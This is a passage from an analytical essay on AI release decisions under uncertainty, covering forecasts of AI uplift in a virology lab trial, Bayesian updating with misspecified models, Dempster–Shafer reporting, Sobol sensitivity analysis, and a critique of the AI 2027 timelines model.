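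| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the comparison is rough because there were only 17 of them. Such errors can carry over into risk estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti, considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also gives significant help with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The forecasters expected a gain of about 15 points on the trial's core tasks, which are easier than the whole process. Anyone who had used their forecast in Righetti's model before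 the trial might have thought the scenario's condition on laboratory skill was nearly met.

After learning the result, the forecasters barely changed their view of the overall danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 kept the same estimate. Some of this stability was reasonable, because the question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, and the trial had no bearing on those. In answers to hypothetical questions, the median risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These points lie almost on a straight line, which implies a risk of about 0.2% even if no novice succeeded, so the group saw AI's help to novices as only a minor part of the present risk.

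### Forecasts that depend on capabilities and safeguards

In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change with AI's abilities. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the questions on which o3 had done so well, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

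It is strange that the experts found a good test score more alarming than half of non-experts being able to make influenza. Small inconsistencies are expected, because these are medians of answers to separate questions. But the experts seem to have taken the score as a sign of much wider abilities, and the trial gives reason to doubt that inference, at least for novices.

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast then implied a risk of 1.5%. Parry and colleagues describe a later survey, which began after the condition had been met, but its median was only 0.3% before anyone knew the result of the trial. The panels and the questions differed somewhat. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score, and others may have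 stopped believing that it meant so much. Whatever the reason, if a policy depends on conditional forecasts, someone needs to check whether the experts still stand by them once the condition is met. Waiting will not soon show which estimate is more accurate, because the probability of ten years without an epidemic is 97% at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, they put the risk at 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the risk AI had added, nearly the same reduction as in the developer's example. However, this estimate is an opinion, not a measurement.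 Part of the reduction also comes from the DNA screening law, which AI developers can't enact, so a developer that credited the full 90% to its own safeguards would overstate their effect.

### Newer systems

The trial used AI systems from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI systems could do, particularly when combined with better interfaces or laboratory automation. The ways people can use AI have also changed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points to evaluations in which AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could already choose and operate several specialised biology programs. This may reduce the expertise a person needs. A threat model built around a novice who asks a chatbot for advice leaves out this possibility, however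 well the trial measured that novice's chances.

The forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. There is little reason to rely on these figures. Forecasters had expected AI to reach its test scores years later than it did, and had greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab, so it is hard to guess whether the new forecasts are too high or too low. Repeating the trial would give better evidence, but each group would need about 430 people, more than five times as many as in 2025, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standard. The 2025 trial ended in August, and newer AI systems had come out by the time its results appeared the following February.

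## Learning from evidence when no model is true

A larger trial or each new year of misuse reports would give the developer better evidence. The developer would still need a rule for using that evidence to decide how much confidence to place in Models A, B and C, and for making a choice based on that confidence. Bayesian statistics provides such a rule, which works well if one of the models is right.

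### Weighting the models and averaging

A Bayesian sees no deep difference between not knowing which model is right and not knowing what will happen under a given model. Both are uncertainty, so both get probabilities. The developer first gives each model a weight, its prior probability. When evidence y arrives, the developer multiplies each weight by the probability of that evidence under the model, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

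P(M | y) = P(y | M) P(M) / Σ P(y | M′) P(M′)

The sum runs over every model M′ on the list. The new weights are the posterior probabilities. The developer averages the models' predictions with these weights and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the developer starts with equal weights on the three models and then sees ten releases without safeguards, none of which causes a catastrophe. The chance of such a record is 99% under Model A, 90% under Model B and 60% under Model C, so the weights become 40%, 36% and 24%. The averaged chance of a catastrophe falls from 2.0% to 1.6%. Immediate release is now worth −6.0 and release with safeguards 6.4, so release with safeguards is still better, though by less than before.

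The best argument for this procedure is that a developer's decision implies weights on the models even if the developer refuses to state them. Immediate release is the best option only if the averaged chance of a catastrophe is below about 0.22%. To stay below that threshold, even a developer that ruled out Model B entirely could give Model C a weight of no more than 2.5%. Anyone who releases immediately is therefore acting as if they were at least 97.5% sure that Model C is wrong, whether or not they have thought about it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, defends rough expert probabilities on similar grounds. Doing nothing is also a choice, and although these probabilities are often imprecise and contested, there is nothing else to base the choice on.

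Watson and Holmes (2015) write in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that robustness is not a problem on a strict Bayesian view, in which people state their beliefs exactly, update them on the data and act. Savage and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of modern Bayesian theory, both admitted that people's probabilities are vaguer than this. Vague priors do limited harm if one of the candidate models is true, because their influence fades as data accumulate. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, therefore recommend Bayesian model averaging in that case, but reject it when none of the candidate models is true.

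### A fair coin and two biased models

To see what goes wrong, we need a measure of how far a model is from the truth. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Here P is the true process, Q is the model, and the sum runs over every possible outcome y. Each term contains the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the model. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero if the model matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise.

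Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that even when all of a Bayesian's models are wrong, under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth as data accumulate. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give a formula for the speed. After n observations, a model's weight is roughly proportional to its prior weight multiplied by e^(−n(d − d*)), where d is its divergence and d* is the smallest divergence among the models considered. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes Berk's result as central to the economic study of learning.

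A learner observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two models, one in which heads has probability 0.3 and one in which it has probability 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by ½ log 2 + ½ log (4/7), or about 0.067, per toss. This equals the difference between the two models' divergences from the fair coin, which are 0.087 for the 0.3 model and 0.020 for the 0.6 model.

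After 200 tosses the growth comes to about 13.35. A learner who began with even odds and saw 100 heads and 100 tails would give odds of about 630,000 to 1 that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The odds vary widely by chance, and in about 7% of 200-toss experiments they would favor the 0.3 model. After 1,000 tosses, they would favor it in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The learner's predictions have also got worse. With equal weights, the learner initially gave heads a 45% chance, which was off by 5 percentage points. The evidence has moved that figure to 60%, which is off by 10. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* that scientists do not normally reason like this. The standard model of cosmology predicts a rate of expansion for the universe that measurements contradict. Collecting more of the same measurements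 does not make cosmologists surer of the version of the model that fits them least badly.

The posterior may never settle on one model. Suppose the coin is fair and the two models give heads a chance of 0.4 and 0.6, so that they are equally far from the truth. After 107 heads in 200 tosses, the learner would favour 0.6 by about 290 to 1, and after 93 heads it would favour 0.4 by the same odds. Over a long series, the learner can keep switching forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

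The learner's actions can also affect which model is closest. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to people whose actions shape the data they see. A developer that always releases its systems with safeguards mostly learns how they behave with safeguards, so the model that best fits its data may be badly wrong about releases without them.

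### When the closest model gives the wrong choice

Suppose someone offers the learner a bet that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The coin is fair, so the bet loses 0.05 on average. A learner who is sure of the 0.6 model will take the bet, while one who believes the 0.3 model will rightly refuse it, even though 0.3 is much further from the true probability.

The same can happen to the developer. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, Model A's divergence is about 0.0013 per release and Model B's is about 0.0034, so evidence favours A. But under A the developer would release immediately, which is the wrong choice at 0.3%. It would have chosen correctly under Model B, or with the equal weights it had before seeing any evidence.

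This is not a practical concern for a real catastrophe, because reaching odds of 100 to 1 for A over B would typically take about 2,200 releases, with six or seven catastrophes along the way. With far less data than that, the posterior stays close to the prior, and the developer's main problem is that the weights it assigns to A and B are guesses. Fraud and small cyberattacks, however, happen often enough for a Bayesian to become quickly and wrongly certain, and an analyst might then carry that certainty over to larger harms.

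Watson and Holmes likewise want to judge misspecification by its effect on decisions. In their example, a statistician fits a bell curve to data from a lopsided distribution. With plenty of data, the estimate of the average may be fine, but the estimated chance that a value falls within a given range may be far off.

### Slower learning

If the learner becomes too sure too fast, one remedy is to learn more slowly. The learner raises the probability of the evidence under each model to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, then multiplies the result by that model's prior weight. A rate of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at a rate of 0 the learner ignores the evidence.

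*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows how much this can help. In one experiment, about half the data points were scattered at random around a flat line, and the rest lay exactly on it, all at the same spot. The models were curves of increasing complexity, and all wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was one of the models, but with 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian averaging still produced a needlessly wavy curve that predicted badly. The paper's method, SafeBayes, set the learning rate to about 0.4 based on the data and predicted well. In related tests, the posterior moved further from the closest model as data accumulated, which shows that Berk's result can fail when its conditions are not met.

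The right rate is hard to find because it depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen tried treating the rate as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule, but the learned rate was still much too high. Another idea is to pick the rate that gives the best predictions, but *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) cites work showing that this is ill-defined, since the rate hardly affects predictions once there is a lot of data.

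In the coin example, a learning rate of 0.4 makes the odds after 200 tosses about 210 to 1 instead of 630,000 to 1, but they still reach 630,000 to 1 after 500 tosses. Slower learning therefore delays the false certainty but doesn't prevent it. Jewson (2026) warns in a review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, that collecting more data generally does not cure misspecification.

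Other methods keep several models permanently. Yao and colleagues use stacking, which weights models to make their combined prediction as accurate as possible, rather than by how probable each model is. McLatchie and colleagues define a new kind of posterior with a similar aim. For the coin, both methods would tend towards a weight of two thirds on 0.6 and one third on 0.3, which predicts heads exactly half the time. McLatchie and colleagues' method has no simple rule for updating on one new observation, so the learner must go back to all the data. A more serious limit for AI risk is that both methods need a record of outcomes to score predictions against. A mixture's prediction also cannot fall outside the range of its models' predictions. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 20%, no weighting of A, B and C will give more than 5%.

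### Checks and a catch-all

The coin learner gives odds of 630,000 to 1 in favor of the 0.6 model, but a simple predictive check would reject that model. If it were true, the chance of getting 100 heads or fewer in 200 tosses would be about 0.3%.

Gelman and Shalizi, following Box, regard such checks as the way to learn that every model on the list is bad. In a study of American state legislatures, Gelman and a colleague first assumed that redrawing electoral districts shifted the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph of the data showed that the main effect was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party it had favoured. The original model did not include this possibility, so updating within that model could not have revealed it.

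Statisticians disagree about whether such checks are sensitive enough, particularly when the same data are used to fit and test the model. A developer also can't learn from a failed check alone what to believe instead, or how to act if nobody has a better model yet.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", can help a learner with plenty of data, but with few data the result depends mostly on how the learner defines the catch-all. Suppose the coin learner gives the catch-all 1% of the prior probability and divides the rest equally between 0.3 and 0.6. Updating requires the probability of the evidence under the catch-all, which has no obvious value. If the catch-all treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its posterior probability after 100 heads in 200 tosses is about 10%. If it treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely, the posterior is about 54%. After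 1,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the catch-all would have most of the posterior probability under either definition. Gelman and Shalizi likewise argue that a catch-all is more than a small technical fix, because including one can change the posterior substantially.

A similar arbitrariness affects ordinary models. Yao and colleagues describe a model with one unknown number, which the data place between about −1 and 1. If the prior for that number is already very wide, making it 10 or 100 times wider barely changes the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about the same factor. Two analysts who agree on everything that matters in practice could therefore give the same threat model very different weights.

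### The chance that the argument itself is unsound

For a catastrophe, the developer can skip the updating and ask directly what a catch-all would add to the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this approach for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster, the full probability is:

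P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | unsound) P(unsound)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in that case. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose the developer has come to trust Model A, which puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and so prefers immediate release. But it also thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind Model A is unsound, in which case it would put the risk at 2%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%, which makes immediate release worth 7.1 and release with safeguards worth 7.7. Release with safeguards is worth 1.1 less than immediate release if Model A is sound but 16 more if it isn't, so a modest doubt about the model is enough to justify the safeguards.

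The correction raises only low estimates. If the developer trusted Model C instead and made the same allowance, the estimated chance of a catastrophe would fall from 5% to 4.7%. Ord and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that extra uncertainty could equally well reduce a risk. It could reduce some estimates, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher.

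#### Where could the 10% come from?

Ord and colleagues look for evidence in records of human error. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as top journals. They treat this retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. One study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

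"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, since each can fail separately. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk from one kind of disaster was below two in a billion. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far larger than the risk itself. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed safety argument can still reach a true conclusion.

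None of these rates comes from AI threat models, but 10% is not unreasonably high for one. If a model had ten steps, each with a 1% chance of serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be 9.6%. The cyber models described earlier contain at least ten assumptions.

#### Where could the 2% come from?

The risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. The developer might fall back on its other models. The equal-weight average of A, B and C is about 2%, but using it brings back the problems with equal weights. If the chance of unsoundness is 10%, falling back on Model B alone gives a total risk of 0.19%, and immediate release is again the best option. Falling back on Model C gives 0.59% and favours safeguards. Immediate release is best only if the fallback figure is below about 1.3%.

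People are bad at producing such figures from intuition. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which members of the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A follow-up survey showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal also warns of "humility bias", in which people who know little about an event give it a 5% chance because anything lower would seem overconfident. Someone who did this for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years would overstate the risk roughly 700-fold. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, similarly objects to arguments that assign an implausible claim a small but significant probability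 without new evidence and then rely on the high stakes to reach their conclusion.

This is a fair objection to an unsupported 2%, but it doesn't refute the formula. Ord and colleagues face a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy it. A developer can apply the same standard by tying the 2% to a particular failure. For example, it might suspect that its tests missed a dangerous capability, estimate how often such tests have missed one before, and use its threat models to estimate the risk if they have missed one this time. The result would still be rough, but colleagues could dispute it and new evidence could change it.

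The developer can also reduce the 10%. Having others redo the calculations independently catches slips, and a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions still provides some assurance if the first fails. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used backup arguments of this kind. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and that any stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

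### Reporting Belief and Plausibility

A single figure such as 2% does not show how much of it rests on evidence. Lohn therefore proposes that experts also report two quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For rolling a star on the die with three unseen sides, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, measures ignorance about the unseen sides.

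Lohn writes the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance as three numbers, [C, N, I]. For the die, these would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A policymaker who already asks for a probability needs to ask only two more questions to get these numbers: how strong is the evidence for the outcome, and how strong is the evidence against it?

The answers can show the developer whether to keep investigating. The developer's 2%, which is C/(C + N), might come from the triplet [0.02, 0.98, 0] or from [0.001, 0.049, 0.95]. In the first case, the experts think they know all they need to, so more tests would waste money. In the second, they know almost nothing, so tests before release could be very valuable.

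The developer still needs a rule for choosing an option from the second triplet, such as averaging or preparing for the worst case, because the best option depends on which number the developer uses. Immediate release is best at the Belief of 0.1%, safeguards are best at the 2% probability, and holding back is best at the Plausibility of 95.1%. The conversion to probability also fails at the extremes. For an expert with a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, say [0.15, 0, 0.85], it gives a probability of 100%.

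Combining several experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. The combined estimate depends on whether the rest of each expert's confidence represents ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, and on how the analyst treats conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

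| What the remaining confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Lohn concedes that no rule for combining evidence is always best and that some give paradoxical results, one kind of which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that a disaster would come from misuse, another is 99% sure that it would come from loss of control, and each gives the remaining 1% to an accident. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes an accident certain, because it is the only cause that neither expert excludes.

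Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives something closer to an average. The skeptics and the concerned group had spent eight weeks reading and debating the same arguments, so Dempster's rule would be hard to justify for them. If it is applied anyway to the triplets that Lohn invented for the two groups, it gives a probability of about 0.15%, because the concerned group's triplet is almost all ignorance and so has little effect on the result. The simple average of the groups' stated probabilities was 12.5%. The developer should release the system immediately if it uses the first figure but hold it back if it uses the second.

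## Sensitivity analysis and the forecasts of AI timelines

Moving p from 0.15% to 12.5% changes what the developer should do. Many other changes to the developer's models would not, and it has limited time to argue about them. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its assumptions change. People often confuse it with uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the result is. SaferAI did an uncertainty analysis when it simulated cyberattacks and got a spread of possible losses. It did a sensitivity analysis when it worked out how much of that spread would disappear if someone learned the true value of one factor.

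### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest method is to start from a best guess, change one assumption, put it back, and then change the next. Starting from Model B, the developer would miss the problem found earlier, because a 5% risk and safeguards that only halve the danger change the best option only in combination.

The method misses this because the assumptions interact. The developer loses 4 from weaker safeguards under Model B but 20 under Model C. Andrea Saltelli, who has written standard textbooks on sensitivity analysis, has a geometric objection to one-at-a-time tests. The possible combinations of assumptions form a box, in which each side is the range of one assumption and the best guess is at the centre. Because the tests vary only one assumption at a time, they never leave the largest ball that fits inside the box. With two assumptions, the ball is a circle that fills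 79% of a square. With ten, it fills about 0.25% of the box. Nearly all the possibilities are then in the corners, where several assumptions are far from the best guess at once.

### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a method that lets all the assumptions vary together, and Saltelli and others extended it. The analyst first measures the variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from its mean, and then works out how much of the variance comes from each assumption. If Y is the result and X is one assumption, the first-order Sobol index of X is:

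S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes X at some value, averages Y over all the other assumptions, and measures how much this average varies as X changes. The index is the share of Y's variance that learning X alone would be expected to remove.

The total Sobol index also counts interactions:

T = 1 − Var(E[Y | everything except X]) / Var(Y)

The total-order index T of an assumption X is the share of the forecast's variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the value of every assumption except X. The first-order index S is the share that learning X alone would remove, on average. When T is much larger than S, most of X's influence depends on the values of the other assumptions.

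Suppose the developer thinks Models A, B and C are equally likely and that, under each model, the safeguards are equally likely to remove 90% or 50% of the danger. Release with safeguards is then worth 7.9 or 7.5 under Model A, 7 or 3 under Model B, and 3 or −17 under Model C. The mean is 1.9 and the variance is 75.5.

| Assumption | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 54% | 78% |
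| Strength of the safeguards | 22% | 46% |

The first-order indices add up to 76%. The other 24% comes from the interaction, which counts towards both total-order indices. A developer that looked only at the first-order indices would underestimate how much the strength of the safeguards matters by about half.

The indices depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If the developer thought the safeguards would remove either 90% or 80% of the danger, the safeguards' total index would fall from 46% to 18%, although they would work the same way in the model. An assumption the analyst never varies has an index of zero, no matter how important it is. The standard formulas also treat the assumptions as independent, which may be false. For example, a system dangerous enough to fit Model C might also be better at getting past safeguards.

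### Switching points

Sobol indices measure only how much the result varies, but the developer needs to know whether to choose differently. If the loss from a catastrophe were five times as large, the value of immediate release under Model B would drop from 0 to −40, but safeguards would still be the best option. By contrast, raising p from 0.20% to 0.25% changes the value of the best option by only 0.25, but makes safeguards the best option instead of immediate release.

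A switching point is the value of an assumption at which the best option changes. For p, the switching points are the 0.22% and 8% found earlier. The strength of the safeguards also has a switching point, which depends on the model.

| Model | Share of the danger that safeguards must remove to be the best option |
|---|---|
| Model A | None is enough |
| Model B | 20% |
| Model C | 84% |
| Equal weights | 61% |

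Under Model A, release with even perfect safeguards would be worth only 8, compared with 9 for immediate release. Under Model C, the assumed 90% is not far above the 84% the developer needs, so evidence about how well the safeguards work could easily change the decision.

The weights on the models have switching points too. If the developer divides the weight between Models A and B, immediate release is best only if Model A gets more than about 86%. If it divides the weight between Models A and C, the threshold is the 97.5% found earlier.

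The developer can find a switching point without assigning probabilities to the possible values. It then only has to judge whether the true value is above or below that point, which is often easier than agreeing on an exact value. With two uncertain assumptions, the switching point becomes a curve. Holding back is better than releasing with safeguards whenever the product of p and the share of the danger that the safeguards leave is more than 0.8%. The threshold for p is therefore 8% if the safeguards leave a tenth of the danger and 1.6% if they leave half.

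### A forecast that reaches infinity

The danger of a future system depends partly on how soon AI gains certain abilities, and forecasters build models to estimate this. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the accompanying model, one of the best known, which estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

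The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend in AI's time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this horizon by how long humans take to do the tasks that AI completes at a given success rate. The forecasters used a success rate of 80%, a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In some simulated futures, the doubling time stayed constant, apart from a separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research. In others, which were given 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

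The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined this second curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α, so that T₀ is 4.5 months and α is 0.1. The first doubling takes T₀, the next takes T₀(1 − α), the next T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

T₀ [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only T₀/α, or 45 months. The time horizon t months after the start is:

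H = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(−6.58)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, and the exponent is log 2 divided by log 0.9. After 22.5 months, the horizon is about 24 hours. After 44 months, it is about nine million years of full-time work. At 45 months it is infinite, and beyond that the formula gives meaningless complex numbers.

The time the curve takes to reach infinity, T₀/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H₀. A Reddit user tested this by running the forecasters' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulations in which each doubling doesn't take 10% less time than the last needed far longer to complete the 36 extra doublings.

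The accelerating curve also obscures the effect of disagreements about the goal. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland put it at 10 years, about 80 times as long. Without the allowance for faster research, the accelerating curve reaches the first threshold after 29 months and the second after 37. With a constant doubling time, it takes 45 and 73 months. An analyst who tested the threshold using only the accelerating curve would conclude that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

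The forecasters fixed α at 10% in every simulation that used the accelerating curve, so its Sobol index within those simulations was zero. They let T₀ vary, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite point 25 to 90 months away. Varying α from 5% to 15% would have moved it almost as much, from 90 months to 30. Readers could not have known from the wide spread of dates that it left out uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland added uncertainty about α in a revision soon afterwards.

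### Tests with the answer built in

The model's more complex method included a sensitivity test that could hardly have failed. The method began by fitting a curve to AI's scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the forecasters put the best human score at 1.5. They assumed that AI's scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that other ceilings made little difference, but they had tried only ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all above the best human score. As titotal points out, with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the best human score and the forecast date would be infinitely far away. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve anyway. The forecasters entered dates for this step directly, although Lifland said the curve had informed those dates.

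Varying a curve's numbers also can't show whether the curve has the right shape, or what a curve of another shape would predict. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One had the same form as the forecasters' accelerating curve, and the other accelerated more gently. They fitted the past about equally well, but the first reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the second had reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible given a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data. Depending on the curve and the threshold, a superhuman coder arrived in about a year, in ten years or never.

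### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project accepted some of these criticisms in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* in December 2025. titotal had run the model backwards and found that it made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3–30%. A bug in the code caused the discrepancy, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. After the group made all the corrections suggested by its own members, titotal and another critic, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

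They rejected the 15-nanosecond test because it lowered the starting horizon without lengthening the first doubling time. On their view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so the two should change together, which shifts the whole curve to the right. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

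The reply answers the test but does not change the algebra. Given today's doubling time, the date when the time horizon becomes infinite still depends only on α, so the forecasters need good reasons for their choice of α. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and the forecasters' main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any length. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal replies that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time.

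The argument that AI's time horizon could become infinite by a finite date is stronger than the objection to it, because an infinite horizon requires only a success rate that stays high however long the task. But the argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins, or that it is the same at every doubling. Lifland tried to estimate α, the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, by judging how much harder some tasks are than others, without looking at what the answers implied for the curve. He got an α of about 7% when comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and about 30% when comparing tasks of weeks with tasks of years. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon would become infinite in 64 months if α stayed at 7%, and in 15 months if it stayed at 30%. Lifland concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative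 to long ones, but kept it because no comparably simple curve fitted better.

The correction from 55% to 30% is large, but whether it should change the developer's decision depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose Model C describes the danger if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, and Model A describes it otherwise. If the safeguards remove 90% of the danger, releasing the system with them is best at any probability above about 2.5%, which includes both forecasts. If they only halve the danger, holding the system back is best above about 31%, so the developer would hold it back on the original forecast and release it with safeguards, by a very small margin, on the corrected one. titotal and the forecasters also disagree about whether anyone should act on forecasts like these, but the calculation shows when the dispute would affect this developer.

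### Eight parameters instead of 33

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The new model has 33 parameters, by the count of METR's Thomas Kwa. In February 2026 Kwa warned, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, that one of them could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This parameter is α in another form, since it sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Kwa doubted that anyone could pin it down, because time horizons are too poorly defined, and built an eight-parameter model that does without them. Its central equation is:

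S′ = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^c × S^(1 − β)

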